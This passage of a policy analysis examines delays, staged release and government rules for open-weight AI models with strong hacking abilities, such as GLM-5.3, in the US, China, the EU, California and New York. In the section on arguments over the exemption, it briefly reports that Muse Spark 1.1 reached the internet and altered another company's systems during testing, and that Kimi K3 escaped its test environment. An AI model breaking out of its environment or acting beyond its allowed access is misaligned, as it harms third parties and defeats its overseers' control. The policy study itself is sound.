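Project Glasswing and the GLM-5.3 delay both gave trusted users first access to a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic kept control of access afterwards because it never published the weights of Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while Zhipu's restrictions ended after two weeks.

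Anthropic could not preserve the defenders' head start, because GLM-5.3 offered a similar ability within five months. Defenders everywhere therefore had several months of warning that such models were coming, which is consistent with the UK AISI estimate of the capability gap. Zhipu's deliberate delay added two weeks to that warning.

Glasswing is a good precedent for only the first stage of an open release. It suggests that early access helps defenders find thousands of flaws, but it gives no evidence on whether defenders can be ready by a date set in advance.

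### A delay without a stopping rule

Zhipu announced the publication date before it had finished the safety evaluation, and it set no stopping rule naming the results that would make it wait longer. Without such a rule, testers who find something alarming during a delay have no agreed way to stop the release.

Thinking Machines says its stages do not automatically end in open weights and that moving to the next stage should depend on what the developer learns about the model and the readiness of defenders. But in July it had not yet decided what evidence would justify each move, how to treat uncertainty, or what should pause a release. It promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions. The stricter rule that Özcan and colleagues propose does not define credible evidence either.

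Fixed release dates help programmers and chipmakers plan, and they guard against delays that amount to a ban. A government could keep these advantages by setting a default date and listing in advance the few findings that would postpone it. For example, it could postpone publication if a copy of the model without safeguards successfully attacked a defended network, or if developers were about to patch a critical flaw in widely used software.

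The first of these findings may not justify any delay. If the model would be just as dangerous three months later, the government needs a capability ceiling instead. The second finding justifies a short extension, because the danger falls once users have installed the patch.

Making publication wait until defenders had patched nearly all known flaws would be a mistake. In the invented example, maintainers would need about 100 days to patch 90% of them. At the speed estimated from Anthropic's figures, they would need nearly five years, a delay long enough to amount to a ban. The rule would also penalize the developers who searched hardest, since each new flaw they reported could postpone their own release. A better rule would count only critical flaws, require someone other than the developer to search for them, and set a maximum delay.

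Testers also need time to produce the findings. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu released the model. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 faster, but their assessment was only preliminary. A two-week delay is therefore probably too short for a full outside evaluation, unless testers get the model before the announcement.

### Leaks during early access

Each partner with early access adds a possible route for a leak. In a dispute prompted by Glasswing, US officials raised concerns about alleged Chinese ties at SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos, and the White House ordered the company's access cut, according to a summary of WIRED's reporting in goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). SK Telecom denied any connection with China. The dispute shows that agreeing on whom to trust is hard, but it is not evidence of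 a leak.

The harm from a leak depends on what access partners have. If they hold the weights, one leak makes the model public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. If they use a hosted model, a dishonest partner can only misuse the service or pass on what it learns. Developers should therefore host the model on their own servers during the early stages. White-box research is harder to protect, unless researchers also work on the developer's machines.

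The list of unpatched flaws must also be kept secret, and in the short run it may be more useful to a criminal than the model itself. Anthropic limits what it has to reveal by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the details that does not disclose them. When it publishes the details later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the finding has not changed. A regulator could require the same of any developer that stages a release, so that outsiders could later check how many flaws were open on publication day without learning what they were beforehand.

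If a model leaks two weeks before its planned publication, attackers gain two weeks at most, so the leak does far less damage than a leak of a model the developer never intended to publish. This is a modest argument for keeping the trusted stages short.

### Biological misuse

Delaying release helps much less against biological weapons than against hacking, because biological defences take years to build. A delay of 14 or 90 days would hardly change how well defended a country was when the weights were released.

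The public account of the GLM-5.3 delay concerns hacking, and the model card includes no test of biological misuse. Yet CAISI had found that GLM-5.2, which shares the same base model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Two weeks of work by security firms would not have addressed that weakness.

A delay before publication leaves time to test a model for biological dangers, but it is useful only if a bad result can stop the release. Thinking Machines puts more hope in leaving specialised knowledge out of the model's training data, though it acknowledges that a capable model might work out what the developer removed.

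Thinking Machines also argues that a model too risky to publish today may become safer to publish as defences improve. In biology, this could justify delaying release, with no fixed date, until a particular defence is in place, such as reliable screening by the main DNA suppliers. Governments promoting open-weight AI would find this much harder to accept than a two-week wait, because a model with dangerous biological abilities could be held back for years. Publishing a filtered version in the meantime would reduce the drawbacks of the delay.

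## Which obligations promoting governments have accepted so far

No law required Zhipu to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, so the delay shows only what one company would accept. Existing laws are the best evidence of what governments would accept, because officials passed them over the objections of people who would have to comply. Voluntary schemes are weaker evidence, and bills and scholars' proposals show only that somebody wants a rule. Much of what the public knows about American and Chinese policy comes from unnamed sources, who may have described options that officials later dropped.

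### The American executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks. The agencies then design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The government can access such a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

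Thirty days would be long enough for a fairly full outside test, since CAISI published its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2's release. Early access need not delay a release, because testers can work while the developer prepares its launch. The order suggests that the administration finds a month of government access tolerable, at least for closed models.

Just Security points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create a licensing system. In practice the review is less voluntary, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Reddy writes that within weeks the government had used the review to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The export-control order that made Anthropic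 switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June also gave other companies a reason to cooperate.

A company that publishes weights would face less of this pressure and would be freer than Anthropic to decline a review. American export rules have no category for model weights, according to Harvard Law Review, and an order issued after publication comes too late.

### The reported exemption for open models

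On 4 August officials went through the White House's finished AI vetting framework with staff from the largest AI companies. Three people familiar with the framework said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The White House has not published the framework, so the evidence for the exemption comes from people who asked for anonymity.

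Those accounts differ on which models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by American companies, while Dahlkamp and colleagues describe one for open models in general. The difference probably matters little to Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says that the framework relies on voluntary cooperation and "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

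The exemption may not be permanent either. Xinhua, summarising American press reports, says open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities improve sharply. Nobody outside the process knows how large an improvement would trigger a review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to big companies, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner found no change by 13 October.

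The exemption fits an older American pattern. Although the two administrations disagreed about much of AI policy, the Biden administration's short-lived export rule on weights also exempted open-source models, as Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported.

### Arguments over the exemption

In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University attributes the exemption from safety review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They wanted to stop export controls and other curbs that some officials had suggested for Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. MacCarthy agrees with them that a ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks they "overshot" by winning the exemption as well.

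One argument for the exemption is that American open-weight developers are trying to catch up and need fewer burdens. Brookings describes policies that impede them as the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. This argument supports avoiding long delays and expensive tests, but it only weakly supports leaving open models out of a voluntary review, because a company could decline a review it found too burdensome.

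Dahlkamp and colleagues mention another possible reason: open models do not yet match the best American models. If the government has tested a closed model, it knows roughly what open models will be able to do several months later. That warning is useful, but the government learns little from it about any particular release. Ten days after the White House meeting, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which came close to the restricted Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

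Supporters also argue that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was correct. The test is a reason to examine what a model can do without its refusals, and a government could do that in a review if it had the weights early.

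MacCarthy's best argument is that a review could protect most people from a model that causes harm by accident, because they run the model as its developer built it. This would be true even if criminals could retrain the model. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after opening the model to the public. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Security researchers say Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

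MacCarthy adds that the exemption weakens the American position in talks with China. If the United States required safety testing of every model as a condition of access to its market, Chinese developers would have a reason to take part. It is uncertain how strong that reason would be, since people can download weights without buying anything. But American diplomats would find it hard to ask China to test its open models while their own government exempted American ones.

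The government can still test open models despite the exemption, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But it loses the developer's cooperation, so it cannot fine-tune the model before publication or see how the developer trained it.

Congress could settle the matter by law, but none of the following three proposals had become law by early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. If it covered open weights, this approval would in effect be a licence to publish. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

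### California and New York

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and does not exempt open-weight models. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the act, deploying a model means making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights.

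Every covered developer must publish a short report on each new model by the time of its release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they decide whether to release a model. For each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

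California's law makes a company's own capability ceiling enforceable but does not set one itself. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including when the developer breaks its published framework. Meta would therefore break the law if it released a model that it had committed to withhold in its framework. It could still rewrite the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons.

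The revenue threshold spares startups, but also some developers of very capable models. At its 2025 revenue, Zhipu would have to submit only the short report, even if its models used enough computing to fall under the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments dropped that prohibition. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar prohibition. Both states thus considered forbidding dangerous releases but ended up only requiring developers to explain them. Supporters of open weights were only some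 of the bills' opponents, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

### China's reported talks with developers

In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

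That month, however, executives at Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference. Both accounts could be accurate if the ministry was only collecting views. The executives also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign users.

### What China's draft export controls cover

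On 16 October, China's Commerce and Science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned and 26 restricted.

China's proposed export bans cover tools that use AI to write and mutate malicious code, and AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They also cover large models trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data that matters most to national security. Models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Technology for finding software flaws with AI would also need a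 licence. DIGITIMES expects the controls to affect the highest-ranked models (*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026).

The draft would treat publishing weights as an export but make approval easy. A ministry spokesperson told 谢 and 黄 that developers open-sourcing a restricted AI technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or access through an API, website or app, even to a restricted model. Members of WAICO, China's new organisation for AI cooperation, would get extra help with exports for joint projects, which fits China's aim of gaining influence in developing countries.

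Automatic licences make sense only for restricted technology. The ministries have proposed to ban some exports outright, and a developer presumably could not avoid such a ban by posting the weights for free. The draft therefore fully restricts a narrow class of models and places a very light condition on the rest.

The draft's main weakness as a safety measure is its criteria for selecting models. Training on sensitive government data doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, and a model trained only on public data may be very good at hacking. The ministries also target malicious code and flaw-finding directly, but a general model can have those skills without being built for hacking. If officials classed GLM-5.3's successor as flaw-finding technology, Zhipu would need a licence for it, but could get one almost automatically by publishing the weights.

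The ministries also intend to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, as the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). In effect, the restriction would rise with the frontier, much like a relative ceiling. This suits economic competition better than safety, because a model that can break into hospitals remains dangerous after a better one appears.

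### The registration rule already in force

One part of the Chinese plan took effect before the list was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology named in the draft. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for exports and guard against possible risks.

Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the approval concerned the transfer of the technology itself rather than access to a new market.

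If the account is accurate, this is the clearest case of a promoting government requiring developers to complete a step before open release. Registration took less than a week, and DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently complied without a public dispute. But the published descriptions mention no dangerous-capability evaluation, so officials mainly learn what a company plans to release.

The ministry could fairly easily add a test by asking developers to attach the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation to their registration or licence application. It could keep the automatic licence for models below a set level. China would not need a new agency, but it would need testers whose judgement the ministry trusted. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* warns that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials may misjudge some models, and that an open model approved by mistake would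 spread worldwide.

In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights, while the ministry presents it as encouragement of open source. For now the text supports the ministry's account, since most AI technology would remain free to export. But the government would also have a procedure that it could tighten later by changing who qualifies for an automatic licence, so a developer planning next year's release has reason to worry.

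### Tiered governance in China

The draft sorts technologies into free, restricted and banned tiers, similar to the three-tier scheme that Chen Bing had proposed in May. But its automatic licensing would let developers publish restricted AI technology without the security assessment that Chen wanted.

Cheung and Wang list several prominent legal scholars who, like Chen, support tiers, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of a model AI law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The academy wrote the model law as independent research, not at the request of China's legislature. It shows that some experts who advise on legislation support tiers, but it does not commit the government.

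Existing Chinese rules on generative AI mostly concern services. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China have had to meet content and security requirements, but a developer that only posts weights is not offering such a service. The standards committee TC260 publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. The September 2025 version warned that flaws in an open base model can spread to models built on it. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

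### The European Union's rules for open models

The European Union also encourages open-source AI, yet it has the strictest rules in force for the most capable open models. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act exempts open-source developers from some technical documentation, partly because anyone can see the weights and architecture. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy.

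This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Publishing weights lets people see how a model is built, but does not make it less dangerous. The preamble adds that developers may find the Act's requirements harder to meet after an open release. Developers therefore have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which may be well before training ends.

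The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. For a standard language model, a common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is above the European threshold but below California's, which is ten times higher.

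Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computing. A hypothetical model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold, but it might still be very good at hacking. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice it first. Computing thresholds are easy to apply before training, but capability tests are a better guide to danger.

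Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and must reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that make a model available in the EU, including by uploading it to a public library such as Hugging Face.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, which exempts most people who adapt models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records would fall far below that threshold. Removing a model's refusals would too, though a criminal who did this would ignore the rule anyway.

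### The European Code of Practice

The Code of Practice details how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French open-weight developer Mistral signed.

Signatories must test for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They set their own limits for acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model stays within them. They generally also have to use independent evaluators, and they must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it.

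The Code requires signatories to make safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. Its examples of safeguards include widening access gradually and not publishing the weights at first. The Code therefore contains some version of all four release conditions, though it lets developers set the ceiling and makes staged release optional.

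A literal reading of the robustness provision would bar open release of any model that needs safeguards to be safe, because no developer has shown that a strong model's safeguards can withstand a well-funded attacker. A developer could avoid this by showing that its model poses an acceptable risk even without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. Whether it could release the model would then depend on the capability test, not on safeguards that anyone can remove.

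Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Zhipu's 2025 revenue, the €15 million limit would apply, which is more than a tenth of that revenue. But an order to recall published weights would not remove the copies people already had.

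The European example shows that a government can promote open-source AI and still require tests of its most capable models. It is weaker evidence of what the United States and China will do. Few European companies train models near the frontier, so the burden falls mostly on foreign developers and the requirement poses little risk to the EU's competitive position.

### International commitments

Companies have made the most specific international promise that bears on open release. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, all of which have published weights, signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The signatories promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The promise has no exception for open weights. The original signatories did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or MiniMax, though MiniMax joined later.

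The follow-up has been poor. The companies had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025, yet METR's list of such frameworks includes none from China. Zhipu endorsed its guidelines for open-weight models 21 months after the deadline. More Chinese companies have joined a domestic pledge, which is also voluntary. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, promised measures that included testing their models by attacking them.

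Governments have promised each other much less. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The channel could help if a modified open-weight model caused an emergency and each side suspected the other. It would not require anyone to test a model before publishing it, but the two governments could use the dialogue to negotiate such a requirement.

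Other international bodies have not created binding duties on open release. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 produced none, and the UN's scientific panel on AI can only advise.

The table shows how far each jurisdiction had gone with the four release conditions by early December 2026. It includes a company's own promises only where a law makes them enforceable.

| Obligation | United States, federal | California and New York | China | European Union |
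|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation before release | Voluntary for the most capable closed models; open models reportedly exempt | Large developers must publish their risk assessments; in force in California, from January 2027 in New York | Registration in force for listed technologies, with no published testing requirement; Chen proposes a security assessment | In force for models with systemic risk, open or closed |
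| Tamper resistance | None | No specific test | None in law | The voluntary Code asks for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks |
| Capability ceiling | None | Developers set and publish their own thresholds; California can fine large ones that break them | Draft bans based mainly on training data and use; Huang proposes a ban based on dangerous abilities | Developers set their own limits under the Code; the Commission can restrict a model |
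| Staged release | Government access up to 30 days before release, voluntary and reportedly for closed models only | None | None in law | An optional measure in the Code, which can include withholding the weights at first |

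## How much the conditions achieve compared with a full restriction

Most obligations that governments have accepted so far fall well short of a ban. One way to compare how much protection they give up is by how long each rule delays the point at which anyone can download a model with a given dangerous capability. Even without a rule, this happens some months after the capability first appears, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Any delay from a rule adds to this gap.

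### The capability gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for hacking. It puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for beginners and others that normally require ten years' experience. It then compared each model's release date with those of the earliest closed models that had similar success rates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI gives less weight to the longer figure because it is based on few networks,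 though real break-ins resemble the network tests more than the short tasks.

By the time open-weight models gain a capability, it is also cheaper to use. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at its developer's advertised price, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do.

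UK AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to matching those two models within weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scores 160 on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

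Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses these scores to estimate a gap that looks wider than UK AISI's, mostly because the two measure it differently. UK AISI measures from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one, while the Epoch figure counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already almost two months old. Closed models passed GLM-5.3's level in April and Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, so the gap was four to five months by UK AISI's method. It then grew again, since the best closed models had reached a score of 171 by October.

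Tests by the security firm Irregular also show open models trailing closed ones by months. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the firm's benchmark of long attacks. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3, launched in July, reached the same threshold, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though it was behind those of the leading models.

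The gap in general ability is similar. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and finds that the gap varies greatly between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, while Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

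There seems to be no comparable estimate, in months, of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. One comparison suggests that the gap can be much smaller in biology. OpenAI's gpt-oss nearly matched the company's best closed model on its test of practical biology, but on Epoch AI's general index it was only about level with o3-mini, a closed model six months older. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single biology test, and the best models score close to experts on that test, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

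A three-month delay in every country would lengthen the hacking gap from the current 4–7 months to 7–10 months, roughly where it stood in 2025. Open models would also be less capable on any given date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months, if not faster. At that rate, a three-month delay would reduce the length of tasks open models can complete on a given date by about 23%, and an eight-month delay would halve it.

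### A three-country example

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model. Developers in country A could publish an equally capable model four months later, developers in country B after six months and developers in country C after twelve. These figures are invented. A staging rule adds three months to a country's date, and a ban removes that country altogether. Everyone else has to wait only for the first country to publish, so

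month of first download = the smallest value of (t + d)

where t is the month in which a country's developers could publish and d is the delay that its government imposes. For a ban, d is infinite.

| Rule | Month of first download | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | None |
| Two-week test in all three countries | 4.5 | Half a month |
| Three-month staging in A | 6 | 2 months |
| Ban in A | 6 | 2 months |
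| Three-month staging in A and B | 7 | 3 months |
| Three-month staging in all three | 7 | 3 months |
| Ban in A, three-month staging in B | 9 | 5 months |
| Ban in A and B | 12 | 8 months |
| Ban in all three | None from these countries | Indefinite |

A ban in A alone delays access by two months, because developers in B then publish. A three-month staging rule in all three countries delays it by three months, even though every developer eventually releases its model. A mild rule that many countries accept can therefore delay access longer than a strict rule in one country. But a ban in both A and B delays access by eight months, so by this measure a ban that the main releasing countries join is far better than staging.

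If A acts alone, a ban brings no more delay than staging, because B publishes in month 6 either way, and it places a heavier burden on A's developers. A staging agreement only has to include the countries that could publish before the delay runs out elsewhere. C's participation would add nothing, because its developers are too slow to do so.

The choice between a stricter rule and one that more governments would join also depends on how likely other governments are to accept each. Suppose government A will adopt whichever rule it proposes, whether or not government B joins. If B refuses, either rule delays access by two months. If B accepts, staging delays access by three months and a ban delays it by eight. Proposing a ban then gives the longer expected delay if B is more than one-sixth as likely to accept a ban as to accept staging.

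A government that promotes open weights would probably not act alone. If government A adopts a rule only when government B does, B's refusal means no delay at all. The threshold then rises, and a ban is the better proposal only if B is at least three-eighths as likely to accept it as to accept staging. If B had an 80% chance of accepting staging, it would need at least a 30% chance of accepting a ban. China offers near-automatic licences and the United States reportedly exempts open models from review, so even 30% looks optimistic for a broad ban.

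Raschka's figures allow a rough calculation for the two countries. If future releases had the same lags as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, a ban in China alone would delay access by 111 days, from 64 to 175. A three-month staging rule in China alone would achieve about 90 of those 111 days. A ban in the United States alone would not delay access, because the Chinese model would still come out first. The lags may change, and American developers might fall further behind if they could no longer learn from Chinese releases. But for now, any rule that leaves out Chinese developers would do little to delay access to the strongest open models.

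### Benefits lost while waiting

Delay also holds back useful work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. Researchers can't easily buy a substitute for open models, because *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds closed models generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. Under either condition, users go without only the next open model's improvement over existing ones, for three months under staging or eight under the two-country ban.

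Whether the longer delay is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly the danger fades. Suppose, again using invented figures, that publishing a model would bring benefits of $1 billion a month and do harm at an initial rate of $3 billion a month, which halves every three months as defenders catch up using closed models. A three-month delay would avoid about $6.5 billion of harm and give up $3 billion of benefits, a net gain of $3.5 billion. An eight-month delay would avoid $10.9 billion of harm but give up $8 billion of benefits, a net gain of $2.9 billion. The best delay would last a little under five months, until the monthly harm had fallen to the level of the monthly benefits. If defenders caught up more slowly, as they seem to in patching software, the best delay would be longer.

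Commey uses a fuller model to score each policy's overall effect on society. With the baseline values, early access for defenders followed by publication scores −1.067, compared with −1.112 for immediate publication with safeguards and −1.459 for permanently hosted access, the closest equivalent of a ban. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, hosted access was the best policy in 18.3% of them, and in 38.2% of the quarter with the most misuse by unskilled attackers. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a ban is right. The baseline early-access period lasts 1.72 years, much longer than the two weeks Zhipu allowed.

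### The cost of running a large model

Few people could run Kimi K3 at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. If each one takes up half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes and would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The larger version of gpt-oss fits on one such chip.

Renting machines or paying a hosting company costs much less than buying the hardware. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attack on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. GLM-5.3 used $1,000 worth of computing to study security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users, and to build working exploits for six recent versions.

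Hardware costs add little delay for a criminal with a modest budget. They do push attackers towards hosting companies that could screen their requests, but this protection would weaken as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

### Theft and other routes

Under a ban, the developer still holds weights that someone could steal. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, through theft or any other route, at a rate of 0.95 a year, which implies an average wait of 1.05 years. If open releases abroad account for 0.5 a year of that rate, a worldwide ban would lengthen the average wait to 2.2 years, because the other routes would remain.

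Distillation may be hard to stop. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using it to copy from Anthropic. A ban on publishing weights would not prevent such copying, but it would stop the copier from publishing the resulting model. Similarly, stolen weights do not become available to everyone if the thief keeps them private. But unlike a three-month delay, a ban requires developers to protect the weights for as long as they remain dangerous.

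### Harms that do not fade

Comparing rules by how long they delay release is least useful where any release would be too dangerous. Suppose that publishing a model created a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic biological attack and that defences never improved. The chance of an attack over ten years would be 9.6%. A three-month delay would reduce it to 9.3%, and an eight-month delay to 9.0%. Reducing it much further would require every country whose developers could publish such a model to keep the weights private for most of the decade.

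Nobody has shown that current models are this dangerous. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus when they used leading AI models instead of the internet alone. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed. If a model were that dangerous, a test or ceiling would have to act as a full restriction.

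### Checking whether developers comply

An agreement between governments also depends on each being able to tell whether the others are keeping it. Open release makes part of this checking easy, because outsiders can repeat the tests. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Zhipu's own scores had also more than doubled, so the Japanese result supports them.

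Repeating a test cannot show when the developer first ran it, or whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Outsiders can't tell, for example, how much testing Zhipu did during its two-week delay.

Hashes like those Anthropic publishes for software flaws could prove that a test report existed before a model was published, without revealing the model early. Before publication, a developer would put one hash of the finished weights and another of the report on a public register. The hashes would later confirm that the published weights and report were the registered ones. The register would also have to show how many reports the developer had filed, or the developer could file several and reveal only the most favourable. Repeating the tests on the published weights would show whether the scores were accurate.

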